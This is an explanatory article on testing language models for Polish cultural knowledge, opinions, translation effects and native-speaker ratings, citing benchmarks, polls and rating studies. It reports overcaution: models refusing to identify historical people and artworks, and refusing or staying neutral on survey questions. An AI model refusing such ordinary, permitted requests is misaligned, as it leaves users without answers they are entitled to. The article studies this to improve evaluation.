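Knowledge is the easiest of the three to test. For *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models*, Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 questions, 100 each on history, geography, culture and tradition, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. A program reduces every word of an answer to its dictionary form and checks whether the required names, dates or phrases are there. An answer gets a point only if it meets every condition.

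At the end of 2024, three models scored above 80 per cent: an experimental version of Google's Gemini (83.00), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (82.67) and GPT-4o (81.33). Grammar and vocabulary make up a third of the total, so it partly measures language skill. Gemini scored 90 per cent for culture and tradition but 69 for grammar.

Polish training data made a large difference to this kind of knowledge. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, scored 62.17 per cent. Its developers built it by enlarging Mistral 7B, which scored 21.83 per cent, and training it further on Polish text and Polish instructions. Some of the gain may come from the larger size, but Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored only 60.00 per cent.

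*PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer and harder test in August 2026, which adds pictures, sound and documents. It has 900 tasks in nine categories. The researchers are releasing only some of them, to keep the rest out of models' training data. *Benchmark PUMA* (Wilkowski, 2026), a Polish blog post, describes several of the public tasks, such as identifying traditional soups from photographs, putting Polish video games in chronological order and following a monologue in Silesian dialect about barbecues and hot weather.

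Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 79.7 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 76.9. OpenAI had no single model that could take the whole test, and its best pair, GPT-5.5 with GPT-Audio, scored 63.9. Three of the categories test transcribing speech, reading scanned text and extracting data from documents, not knowledge of a culture. Leaving them out raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's average only slightly, to 80.0, but scores differ widely across the remaining categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83 per cent on contemporary life and 56 on sounds and music. Claude Fable 5, which takes no audio, scored 85 on geography but only 62 on contemporary life.

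A low score can also result from cautious refusals. Dadas and colleagues report that OpenAI's models often refused to identify people and works of art, even historical ones, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Tests of knowledge should therefore count refusals separately from errors.

Neither benchmark can score the advice about Christmas Eve supper, because a list of required words can't separate good advice from bad. Both are also limited to questions with settled answers, so they leave out most of what Poles argue about.

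### Comparing a model with an opinion poll

For opinions, the usual method is to put a survey question to the model many times and compare its answers with those of a population. In 2024 CBOS, Poland's state polling agency, asked whether the law should allow civil partnerships for two people of the same sex who live together. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent were in favour and 43 per cent against, which leaves 5 per cent without an opinion. Suppose two models answer the same question 20 times each in Polish:

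| Answer | Poles (CBOS, 2024) | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 52% | 90% | 10% |
| Against | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| No opinion, or declines | 5% | 10% | 90% |

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the differences:

distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

where *p* is the share of Poles who gave an answer and *q* is the model's share. For Model A this is ½ × (38 + 43 + 5) = 43 points, so 43 per cent of its answers would have to change to match the poll. For Model B it is ½ × (42 + 43 + 85) = 85 points.

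Many researchers drop refusals before comparing models' answers with people's, so a model that almost always declines would look the same as one that almost always takes a side. With refusals dropped, both models' remaining answers are 100 per cent in favour, compared with 54.7 per cent of Poles with an opinion, a distance of 45.3 points for each model.

A distance of zero may not be what a user needs, either. A model could reach it by answering in favour 52 per cent of the time and against 43 per cent of the time. This would simulate Polish society well, but it would make the model a poor adviser, because a user who asked twice might well get opposite answers.

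Other formulas compare the model with one person at a time. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, use

score = 1 − |*a* − *m*| / *R*

where *a* is the person's answer, *m* is the model's most frequent answer and *R* is the number of possible answers. This formula favours models that stay in the middle. CBOS also asked Poles in 2024 to place their attitude to gays and lesbians on a scale from 1 (rejection) to 7 (complete acceptance). On the accepting side, at 5 to 7, were 43 per cent, and 36 per cent were at 1 to 3. Only 19 per cent chose 4. But a model that always answered 4 would never be more than three steps from anyone, so its score could not fall below 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, for any respondent. A model that answered 7 could score as low as 0.14.

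The effect may be visible in real results. Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, and they are also the two models that the study says tend to answer at the midpoint.

### The same model can look close or distant

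How a model produces its answers can matter more than which model it is. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. He rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and took the average squared difference from each country's mean answers. Between real populations, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran).

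Mistral 7B's answers differed from Americans' by 0.022 when it could reason first and picked each word at random, in proportion to the word's probability. The difference was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germans and Iranians, when it always picked the most probable word. Chatbots normally pick words at random, so Libovický recommends letting the model reason first and sampling dozens of answers.

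A model can also match a population's average answers while combining opinions in a way that no population does. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared such correlations across all pairs of questions. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart on this measure, but Mistral was 1.62 away from Americans in the same setting where its average answers were closest to theirs.

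Even the order of the options can determine the result. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites work in which models' political answers became statistically random once the researchers corrected for the models' preference for certain positions in the list. Testers therefore have to shuffle the options and reword the questions. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) combines the answers to several wordings of each statement for this reason.

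A Polish test need not depend on one CBOS poll. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) combines the European Values Study with the World Values Survey and converts the answers to each question into the share of a country's people in favour. A tester can do the same for Poland, provided the report gives the survey date, because results can change quickly. Support for same-sex civil partnerships rose from 25 per cent when CBOS first asked in 2011 to 62.1 per cent in November 2025, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state polling agency finds record support for same sex partnerships* (2025). A model that exactly reproduced the 2024 poll would be ten points out a year later. The 2025 poll also offered separate answers for partnerships with the full rights of marriage (30.6 per cent) and partnerships with fewer rights (31.5 per cent), so some of the rise could come from the change in answer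 options.

### Whose opinions models resemble

Wightman and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of richer, better-educated and less religious Europeans. On average, Sweden was the closest country and Bulgaria the furthest. Roman Catholics were further from the models than Protestants. If these patterns hold within Poland, the models would match the views of a well-off secular graduate better than those of a devout Catholic on a low income, and a national average would hide this difference. The researchers asked every question in English, so their results describe opinions that could carry over into Polish but don't show whether they do.

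A popular explanation is that models have American values by default. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models with the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which gives national cultures six scores, such as individualism and tolerance of unequal power. Each model answered the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times as a person from each of six countries, which did not include Poland.

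When no country was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. When told to answer as French people would, all eight were still closer to the United States than to France. Added up across the six scores, their gap from the United States was on average 72 points smaller than their gap from France. Telling a chatbot to "answer as a Pole" may therefore not make its answers match Polish values.

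But two of the other models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came out closest to Iran. Both are American, so something other than nationality must affect the scores. One possibility is that Hofstede's formulas magnify small effects of wording. They multiply differences between average answers by 25 to 40, so a half-point shift on a single question, which a slightly different wording could produce, moves a country score by 12 to 20 points.

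Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached a different conclusion using more natural material. They collected 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Language models scored how agreeing with each statement relates to Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, and people checked a sample of the scores. Two American and two Chinese models then argued for and against each statement and took a side, in both English and Chinese.

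The American models tended to differ from the Chinese ones in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people, and changing the language had little effect. But for the main comparison, Negru and colleagues kept only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, then stretched the scores to fit Hofstede's scale. This method can show the direction of a difference but exaggerates its size. Two models per country is also a small sample.

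The two studies disagree about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Negru and colleagues found Chinese tendencies in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen, while Luther and Brown found two other DeepSeek models further from China than any other company's models. The studies tested different versions and used different methods, and either could explain the disagreement. Until the methods agree better, a claim such as "this model has American values" depends heavily on the questionnaire used.

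### Why models give neutral answers, and what scenarios add

Survey questions call for opinions, which alignment training often teaches models not to give. A model asked how important religion is in its life may reply that it has no personal beliefs, or pick a number in the middle of the scale. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. On questions about homophobia and same-sex couples, most models either refused or supported equal rights. Excluding refusals from such a survey removes many of the questions on which people disagree most.

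Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replace the opinion with a decision. Instead of asking how important religion is, they describe a company that wants to exchange religious holidays for days off that employees choose themselves, and ask whether the model would support or oppose the plan. They then read off the probabilities of the two answers:

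*P* = *p*(secular option) / [*p*(secular option) + *p*(traditional option)]

They also shuffle the two options.

Testing models with scenarios reveals differences that direct questions miss. When one small Qwen model was asked directly, 40 per cent of its answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. A small Llama model refused 10 per cent of questions when told to answer as someone from a given country, and 30 per cent when given a detailed profile of that person. When given scenarios, all three models in the study moved towards secular and individualist choices.

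The formula produces an answer partly by leaving out refusals. If a model gives a probability of 6 per cent to the secular option, 2 per cent to the traditional one and 92 per cent to some form of refusal, *P* is still 0.75. The model may really lean towards the secular option, but a user would hardly ever see it. A test of what Polish users receive has to include refusals.

A scenario may also measure something different from what the original question measures. A devout person, for example, may still prefer to choose their own days off. Dang and colleagues checked this by giving 65 Vietnamese people the survey questions and the matching scenarios. The answers were significantly related for six of the ten values. For the other four, a tester can't assume that the scenario measures the same value as the question, though a weak relation would be easy to miss with only 65 people.

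Requests for advice are a better test still for a chatbot, because they are what people write to it. The parent's question about Christmas Eve supper mentions no value and lists no options. The model has to answer without being told whether the grandfather's feelings matter, whether the son should come alone, or whether to offer an opinion at all. A program can't score the reply, so Poles have to read it. They should include practising Catholics and people who never go to church, in different age groups. They should be asked whether the advice would be acceptable in a family they know, which is easier to agree on than whether they share the opinion in the reply.

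### The same dilemma in six languages

Scenarios can also show whether a model's judgement changes with the language of the question. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese and translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, with checks by language students. Each dilemma sets one of twelve Chinese social values, such as patriotism, honesty or the rule of law, against a conflicting choice. The models rated how well the choice that upheld the value described their own. Average ratings, apparently rescaled to run up to 100, were:

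| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral's support for Chinese values was lowest in Chinese, 28 points below its support in Russian. A model that adapts to its users would show the opposite pattern. Mistral learned mostly from English text, so weak Chinese is a more likely cause than a change of values. The larger Qwen model varied by less than five points. To tell a change of values from a failure to understand, a tester could first ask the model to summarise each dilemma in the same language and leave out those it gets wrong.

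We can learn little about Chinese culture in particular from the high scores, because the conflicting choice puts personal or short-term gain first, and most people anywhere would prefer honesty to that. A Polish version would need dilemmas with a respectable reason on each side, like the quarrel over the Christmas Eve guest.

### What survives translation into Polish

A model might also judge a case differently in Polish because the translation changed the case. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) offers good evidence that this is usually a small problem. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish, for about $200. People had already labelled the posts for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

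Skórski then trained simple classifiers to recover these labels, once from the English posts and once from the Polish translations. He scored them by the probability that a classifier ranks a post with the label above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. On the Reddit posts, the score for care was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The score for authority fell the most, from 0.801 to 0.785. Translation therefore preserved most of the moral content that a classifier can detect.

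Skórski suggests that authority did worst because Poles express it differently. But no Pole wrote or labelled any of the posts, so Polish attitudes to authority had little chance to affect the result. Small losses in translation seem a simpler explanation, as does the possibility that the program that turned the posts into numbers handled Polish less well. Without Polish labellers, the study also can't show whether Poles would have given the posts the same labels. It does show that an English moral judgement can carry over into Polish more or less intact. This is useful for researchers, but it also means that American judgements in translated training data will carry over.

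Translation is less reliable for slang, vulgarity and wording tied to a culture. In one Reddit post, someone asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. The translation rendered "sleeping with her" as *przeleciałem ją*, which is closer to "I screwed her". This makes the narrator sound more callous, and a reader might well judge him more harshly. Translations were also less faithful for posts in African American English, where the model had to paraphrase. Moral dilemmas for a Polish test therefore need a Polish editor even when the translation is grammatical, and those that depend on slang are better written in Polish from the start.

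### Harms that an outsider may miss

Some offensive requests look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the local history. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) introduced a distinction between global harms, which people everywhere recognise as harmful, and local harms, which take cultural or historical knowledge to understand. A question about how to kill oneself is a global harm. The paper's example of a local harm is a Filipino question about why the Badjao should not receive an education. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out.

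Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labelled 34 per cent of them as local. The share ranged from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino, and was about a quarter in Russian and Serbian, the two Slavic languages in the set. These figures depend on what the writers happened to think of, so they can't be used to predict a Polish share.

Aakanksha and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages. Training on local harms alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8 per cent, more than training on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced harmful answers to local prompts, but by less. This 2024 result comes from one small model, with GPT-4 as the grader, but it is a reason to include native examples even in general safety training.

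A local harm in this sense doesn't have to involve a local value. Once someone explains who the Badjao are, a reader in Warsaw or Chicago can see what is wrong with the question. Many mistakes that look like a clash of values may be gaps in knowledge, and a tester can check by adding the missing fact to the prompt. If the answer improves, the model lacked the fact; otherwise, the model probably weighs the fact differently from the people who object.

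### Whose norms should a Polish answer follow?

Even people who know all the facts disagree about what a good answer would be. Negru and colleagues found that models kept much the same values in English and Chinese, and they describe this as an inability to adapt to users. Xu and colleagues have the opposite concern, that a model can answer the same dilemma differently in different languages. A model can't satisfy both, so test designers need to choose a standard before they can score its answers.

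A model could handle questions about local values in at least three ways. It could hold the same values in every language, follow the majority where the language is spoken, or give a fair account of how people there disagree. These approaches can lead to very different answers on abortion. In a February 2024 poll in Poland by CBOS, 29 per cent of respondents said the law should allow abortion when a woman simply does not want a child, while 41 per cent were firmly against and another 22 per cent were less firmly against.

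| Standard | What the model would tell a Polish user |
|---|---|
| Same values in every language | Whatever it tells an English user, including that it won't take sides |
| Local majority | That the law should not allow it, with 63 per cent of Poles |
| Fair account of disagreement | Which positions Poles hold, how common they are and what reasons people give |

The argument for applying the same values in every language is that a person's language is a poor guide to their beliefs. Polish speakers live in Chicago and Dublin as well as in Kraków, and it would be odd if a bilingual woman got different advice about her pregnancy in Polish than in English. This standard is also the easiest to test, because a tester only has to compare the English and Polish answers. But consistency doesn't justify the values themselves, because if the English answers reflect American preference data, the Polish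 answers will too.

Majority opinion differs between groups, which complicates the seemingly more respectful approach of following it. CBOS found that 58 per cent of Poles who do not practise a religion would allow abortion in this situation, as would 48 per cent of the youngest respondents. A year earlier the figures had been 36 and 34 per cent. The answer also depends on the question. In November 2025, 62.1 per cent supported civil partnerships for same-sex couples, but a poll the next month found nearly half in favour of recognising same-sex marriages from other EU countries, according to Polskie Radio's *Nearly half of Poles support recognizing same-sex marriages from other EU states* (2025). A chatbot that followed the majority on partnerships would have argued against them in 2011 and for them in 2024, although the arguments had hardly changed. The strongest objection is that if most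 people in a country despised a minority, a model held to this standard would have to endorse that contempt.

A fair account avoids these problems but is harder to write than it looks, because a model trained on news and political debate may describe two hostile camps. For its report on Polish views of abortion, *Z troską i empatią* ("With care and empathy"), More in Common deliberately avoided making people declare themselves for or against. The report concludes that Poles do not see the issue through the political dispute. The CBOS poll supports this conclusion, since most respondents supported legal abortion in some circumstances and opposed it in others. An answer that gave each camp one paragraph would therefore misdescribe Polish opinion, even though it would be balanced.

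To test whether an answer is fair, a tester can show it to people with different views and ask each whether it states their position as they would put it. The tester can check its percentages against a dated poll. This standard also has limits. The parent planning Christmas Eve supper wants help with a decision, and a summary of public opinion would not provide it. The model can also fairly describe the views of the 36 per cent who feel averse to gays and lesbians without treating the son's boyfriend as a problem.

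Using a single standard for every question therefore seems a mistake. If a user asks what Poles usually bring to a name-day party, the right answer is what most Poles bring. On a moral question that divides the country, a fair account of the disagreement serves more users than either of the other standards. Factual answers should be the same in every language.

### The wording of wartime history

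Writers in English sometimes use "Polish death camps" for the camps in occupied Poland where Nazi Germany murdered Jews and others. They may mean only the location, but Germany built and ran the camps, and the literal translation, *polskie obozy śmierci*, reads in Polish as a claim that Poles did. All three standards lead to the same judgement here. The phrase is misleading in any language, most Poles would object to it, and a fair account of the disagreement would not present Polish responsibility for the camps as one of the reasonable views.

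A direct question, such as who ran Treblinka, is unlikely to reveal a fault. The test also needs questions that assume the error, such as *Dlaczego Polacy zbudowali obozy śmierci?* ("Why did the Poles build the death camps?"). In an earlier post about testing models on the Polish school-leaving exam in history, Wilkowski lists as one problem that they tend to confirm imposed interpretations.

Translation is a harder case. Suppose a user asks for a Polish version of "My grandfather died in a Polish death camp." A literal translation would make the user seem to accuse Poland of running the camp. The phrase *w niemieckim obozie śmierci w okupowanej Polsce* ("in a German death camp in occupied Poland") is accurate, but it isn't what the user wrote. The model should probably use the accurate version and mention the change in one sentence, though a historian quoting a document would need the literal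 one.

The standards conflict over Volhynia, now in western Ukraine, where Ukrainian nationalists killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians during the Second World War, most of them in 1943. Poles commonly call this *rzeź wołyńska* ("the Volhynia massacre") or genocide, while Ukrainians commonly call it the Volhynia tragedy. A model that followed each local majority would use the harsher term with Poles and the milder one with Ukrainians. Using a single term everywhere would be consistent, but it would mean taking a side. A fair answer would state who killed whom, and roughly how many, in the same way in both languages, then explain which term each country uses and why the other objects. The tester can ask about the killings in Polish and in Ukrainian, have a bilingual historian list the facts in each answer, and count those that appear in only one.

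## Running an evaluation with native speakers

Polish readers need to judge whether a reply sounds Polish and suits its reader. To get reliable judgements, the tester has to write prompts, choose texts to compare with the model's replies, find suitable raters, and decide what to ask them and how many answers are needed.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the fullest example to follow. Native speakers rated pairs of chatbot replies in 47 language varieties, including Polish. Each pair had at least three raters, and the dataset contains 81,014 annotations of 6,423 pairs. The replies came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

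The study builds on audience design, an idea from the linguist Allan Bell (1984). People change their style to suit whoever they are talking to, and sometimes to resemble an absent group they identify with, as when a teenager in a small town talks like a Warsaw rapper. If Bell is right, there is no single native way to write Polish, and raters can judge a reply only if they know whom it is for. The MENLO prompts therefore name a setting or a listener. Raters scored the replies from 1 to 5, each on one of four dimensions. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha for Polish, a measure of agreement among raters where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

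| Dimension | What raters judged | Alpha, Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar, vocabulary, coherence, clarity | 0.79 |
| Tone | Whether the reply is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | 0.83 |
| Localized tone | Formality, humour, local expressions, cultural fit | 0.86 |
| Localized factuality | Accuracy and completeness of local facts | 0.82 |

Agreement between raters averaged 0.83 for Polish and 0.84 across all languages. These figures do not measure how good the models' Polish was. The published tables break down agreement by language, but not the ratings. The dataset is open, so anyone can work out the Polish ratings.

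### Writing the prompts in Polish

Native speakers translated and adapted the MENLO prompts from English templates with gaps for the country, nationality or holiday. In one template, the user wants to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. In another, the user is staying with a host family over a holiday. A visitor to Poland might ask a chatbot about these situations, but a Pole would be unlikely to.

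Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers organise their writing, but they used templates to cover the same material in every language. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) notes that writing tests directly in each language also takes longer.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) provides some evidence from Basque that native prompts are worth the effort. It describes an "arena", where people type in their own question and choose between two models' replies. About 1,680 Basque speakers gave 12,890 preferences in 14 days. Their ranking of the models closely matched the ranking from automatic Basque tests, especially tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Those tests also covered different subjects from the translated ones, so the language of origin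 may not be the only reason for the closer match.

For a Polish study, the tester could ask people of different ages and occupations what they last had to write to an office, a teacher or a landlord, and turn their answers into prompts. Here is a made-up one:

*Od tygodnia mam zimne kaloryfery. Jak napisać do spółdzielni, żeby wreszcie coś z tym zrobili?*

This means "My radiators have been cold for a week. How should I write to the housing cooperative so that they finally do something about it?" It makes clear who is writing to whom and involves an institution, the housing cooperative, that an English template would probably leave out.

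### What Polish readers noticed in PLLuM's arena

*PLLuM* also reports an arena evaluation, in which native Polish speakers each prepared a small, varied set of instructions, saw two models' replies side by side and picked the better one. They gave their reasons by choosing from factual correctness, linguistic correctness, presentation and length, or by adding their own.

The most prominent fault was influence from English, in formatting, punctuation and translated phrases. In emails, for example, the content was correct Polish, but the openings and closings followed English conventions. This is the best direct evidence that Polish readers notice the problem in chatbot replies. The paper doesn't report the number of raters or votes, or how often each fault occurred, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The list of reasons also had no entry for foreign-sounding text, so a rater who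 noticed a stock phrase carried over from English had to file it under linguistic correctness or write a comment.

In a second evaluation, experts marked essays that four models had written for a task from the *matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam. Each model wrote ten short essays, which had to refer to Polish literature. The experts counted language errors and cultural references:

| Model | Language errors | Polish references | Foreign references |
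|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| PLLuM-8x7B-chat | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| Bielik-11B-v2.3 | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44 | 4 | 12 |

The total for language errors here is the sum of the paper's separate counts for vocabulary, word formation, syntax, inflection and style. GPT-4 wrote the most correct Polish, but its essays contained no references to Polish works or culture. An evaluation that counted only errors would have ranked it first even though its essays missed the point of the task.

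The differences are less certain than they look. If GPT-4 and PLLuM made errors at the same rate, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 17 would occur by chance about one time in six. The counts also aren't adjusted for essay length, and longer essays have more room for both errors and references. Bielik's 30 errors, for example, could partly reflect longer essays.

Neither evaluation included replies by Polish writers, so we can't tell how many faults the same readers would have found in ordinary human Polish.

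### Four replies to every prompt

A stronger design gives every prompt four replies and hides their origins from the raters:

1. A native writer answers in Polish, without seeing any model's reply or using a chatbot.
2. The model under test answers in Polish.
3. The same model answers an English translation of the prompt, and a professional translator puts its reply into Polish.
4. A model with extra Polish training answers in Polish.

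The replies to the question about the radiators might begin like this (all made up):

| Origin | Opening | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Native writer | *Najlepiej krótko: od kiedy nie grzeją, w których pokojach i do kiedy mają to naprawić.* | Best keep it short: since when they've been off, in which rooms, and by when they should fix it. |
| Model, in Polish | *Rozumiem, jak frustrujące to musi być! Oto profesjonalna wiadomość, której możesz użyć:* | I understand how frustrating this must be! Here is a professional message you can use: |
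| Model, translated from English | *Przykro mi, że musisz się z tym mierzyć. Oto uprzejmy, ale stanowczy e-mail:* | I'm sorry you have to deal with this. Here is a polite but firm email: |
| Polish-tuned model | *Proponuję wysłać pismo o następującej treści:* | I suggest sending a letter with the following text: |

Raters then compare the replies two at a time. Four of the six possible pairings are especially useful:

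| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Native writer and translated reply | Whether these raters can detect translated chatbot text at all |
| Native writer and model's Polish | The whole distance between the model and a Polish writer, whatever its cause |
| Model's Polish and translated reply | What changes when the model writes in Polish itself |
| Model's Polish and Polish-tuned model | The effect of Polish training, if both models started from the same base |

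Comparing the native writer's reply with the translated one shows whether raters can tell the two apart. If they find both equally Polish, they may be missing the signs of translation, and a good result for the model's own Polish would mean little.

If the model's Polish sounds as foreign as the translation, and both sound more foreign than the native writer's replies, English habits are a likely cause. But a skilled translator will remove some of the awkwardness, so the translated reply could sound more natural than the model's own. Also machine-translating some of the English replies would show how much the result depends on the translator.

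Llama-PLLuM-70B-chat is a good source of Polish-tuned replies to compare with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, because both models come from the same Llama base. The PLLuM team added training on Polish text, example answers and preferences, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all three. Comparing PLLuM with a leading commercial model would help a company choose between them, but it could not isolate the effect of Polish training because the two models also differ in size, age and much else.

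Native writers also differ from models in ways unrelated to English. They may write less, use fewer headings and skip expressions of sympathy. A small parallel study can help identify these differences by having English speakers compare human and model replies to the same prompts translated into English. If they also object to "I understand how frustrating this must be!", Poles are probably reacting to a general chatbot habit rather than to the influence of English.

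### Finding raters who can hear the difference

Studies use "native speaker" and similar terms loosely. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, used native and "near-native" speakers as raters. The near-native speakers included a Chinese rater for Korean who had studied the language for ten years and another for Spanish who had studied it for eight. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), two of the native Japanese raters had grown up in Southeast Asia and attended international schools. Such raters may check facts or meaning well but fail to notice that an email opens in a way no one in Japan would write.

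Whitehouse and colleagues wanted raters from the region where people speak each variety. The company that supplied most of them recruited there "whenever possible" and required everyone to pass a language test. *JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural errors in Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and English, set the clearer rule that raters must have spent at least half their lives in the country. A Polish study could require raters to have gone to school in Poland and to live there now. It should also record their age, region, education and occupation, how much English they read and write, and how often they use chatbots.

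Raters then need to be tested. MENLO's raters had to match the researchers' answers on 80 per cent of practice items, but the items were in English, so passing showed that a rater understood the guidelines, not that they could judge whether Polish sounds natural. The screening test in *BaatCheet* (2026), a study of translated dialogue in Indian languages, was closer to what a Polish study needs. It had 12 questions, some of them on colloquial register, and candidates had to get at least nine right. For Russian, *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes separate exams for different fields, such as editing and translation, with reference answers by specialists.

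A Polish screening test could use 12 short replies, half by native writers and half with planted faults, such as an English email formula or a switch from *Pan* to *ty*. Candidates should lose points for flagging good Polish as well as for missing a fault, because otherwise the test would favour people who object to everything.

Payment can also affect the quality of the ratings. The organisers of the Basque arena gave prizes to active users and had to ban some who voted carelessly to win. Paying by the hour avoids that incentive. Showing a few pairs a second time, with the replies swapped, reveals raters who always choose the reply on the left.

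### Three questions and a pen

Whitehouse and colleagues wrote a separate rubric, or scoring guide, for each kind of prompt. Shortened, the one for formality and politeness reads:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | No understanding of formal or informal language, or a tone far too formal or informal |
| 2 | Limited understanding, with significant errors |
| 3 | No significant errors, but not the most suitable forms |
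| 4 | Good use of formal or informal language |
| 5 | "a tone that is perfectly suited to the context" |

Polish raters would need a more exact version of the rubric. If a reply to someone who wrote *Pan* contains a single *Ci*, one rater may consider it a significant error and another may overlook it. The Polish rubric could specify that any unprompted switch from *Pan* to *ty* scores 2 at most.

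Clear guidelines usually take more than one attempt. In MENLO's pilot, the researchers struggled to agree about localized tone even in languages they spoke. After they made the prompts and guidelines more concrete, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75 to 84 per cent across the five pilot languages, although it fell from 79 to 71 per cent in Italian.

A rubric can also bring English chatbot habits into the evaluation. The MENLO guide to fluency lists bullet points among the "advanced structures" of a good reply, and the guide to an insightful tone rewards follow-up questions. A Polish writer who answered the question about the radiators in two plain lines could lose points on both. Raters could follow such a guide, agree closely, and still reward the habits the study is supposed to detect.

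Raters in a Polish study should therefore answer three questions about each pair, and be free to answer "no difference" to any of them:

- *Która odpowiedź bardziej pomaga?* ("Which reply helps more?")
- *Która brzmi bardziej obco?* ("Which sounds more foreign?")
- *Która lepiej pasuje do sytuacji?* ("Which suits the situation better?")

The question about helpfulness should come first, because people who have just looked for foreign phrases may judge the whole reply more harshly.

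The answers to such questions often differ. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2 per cent of pairs, the raters preferred one reply on one criterion and the other reply on another. The Basque arena also collected separate votes for language and content. A Llama model with extra Basque training scored 1,083 for language, about the same as GPT-4o (1,093), but 1,127 for content, compared with GPT-4o's 1,183. A single vote for the better reply would not have shown how good the Llama model's Basque was.

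After answering, raters mark the words that bothered them, which gives a developer more to work with than a numerical score does. In *JuICE*, two native speakers separately highlighted the errors in each reply, explained them and graded how serious they were, then checked each other's marks. They found an average of 2.26 errors per reply, of which 0.60 were highly serious. In the made-up reply about the radiators, a rater might mark *jak frustrujące to musi być* and explain that it follows English word order, and that a Pole would more likely write *jakie to musi być frustrujące*.

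Obvious mistakes may distract raters from subtler ones. In the JuICE study, 59.9 per cent of the errors people marked in Bengali were language mistakes, and the researchers suggest that these drew attention away from cultural ones. Polish raters could read each reply twice, once for tone and forms of address and once for wording.

### How many pairs are enough

Small samples are enough to find large differences but not small ones. Suppose that Poles prefer the native writer's reply to the model's in 55 per cent of pairs. To distinguish this from an even split, the study needs about

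*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780 pairs

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a preference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real 55 per cent preference. The two square roots measure how much a single vote varies if the true share is 50 or 55 per cent, and the bottom line is the difference to be detected. The number falls quickly as the preference grows:

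| True preference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

These are minimums, calculated as if raters always chose one of the replies. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, 38.4 per cent of naturalness judgements were ties. At that rate, getting 780 clear choices would take about 1,270 pairs. But ties ranged from 2.5 per cent in Hindi to 95.1 per cent in French, and at the French rate it would take about 16,000 pairs. The French replies may have been equally natural, but the study had only 15 raters across seven languages, so one rater's habits could also have made a large difference. A pilot with 50 Polish pairs would give a rough idea of the tie rate before the tester commits to a budget.

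Adding raters does not replace adding prompts. If three people each judge the same 260 pairs, the study has 780 votes, but people who see the same two replies tend to vote alike. With *m* raters per pair and a correlation *r* between their votes, the votes are worth about

votes / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. If *r* is 0.4, the 780 votes are worth about 430.

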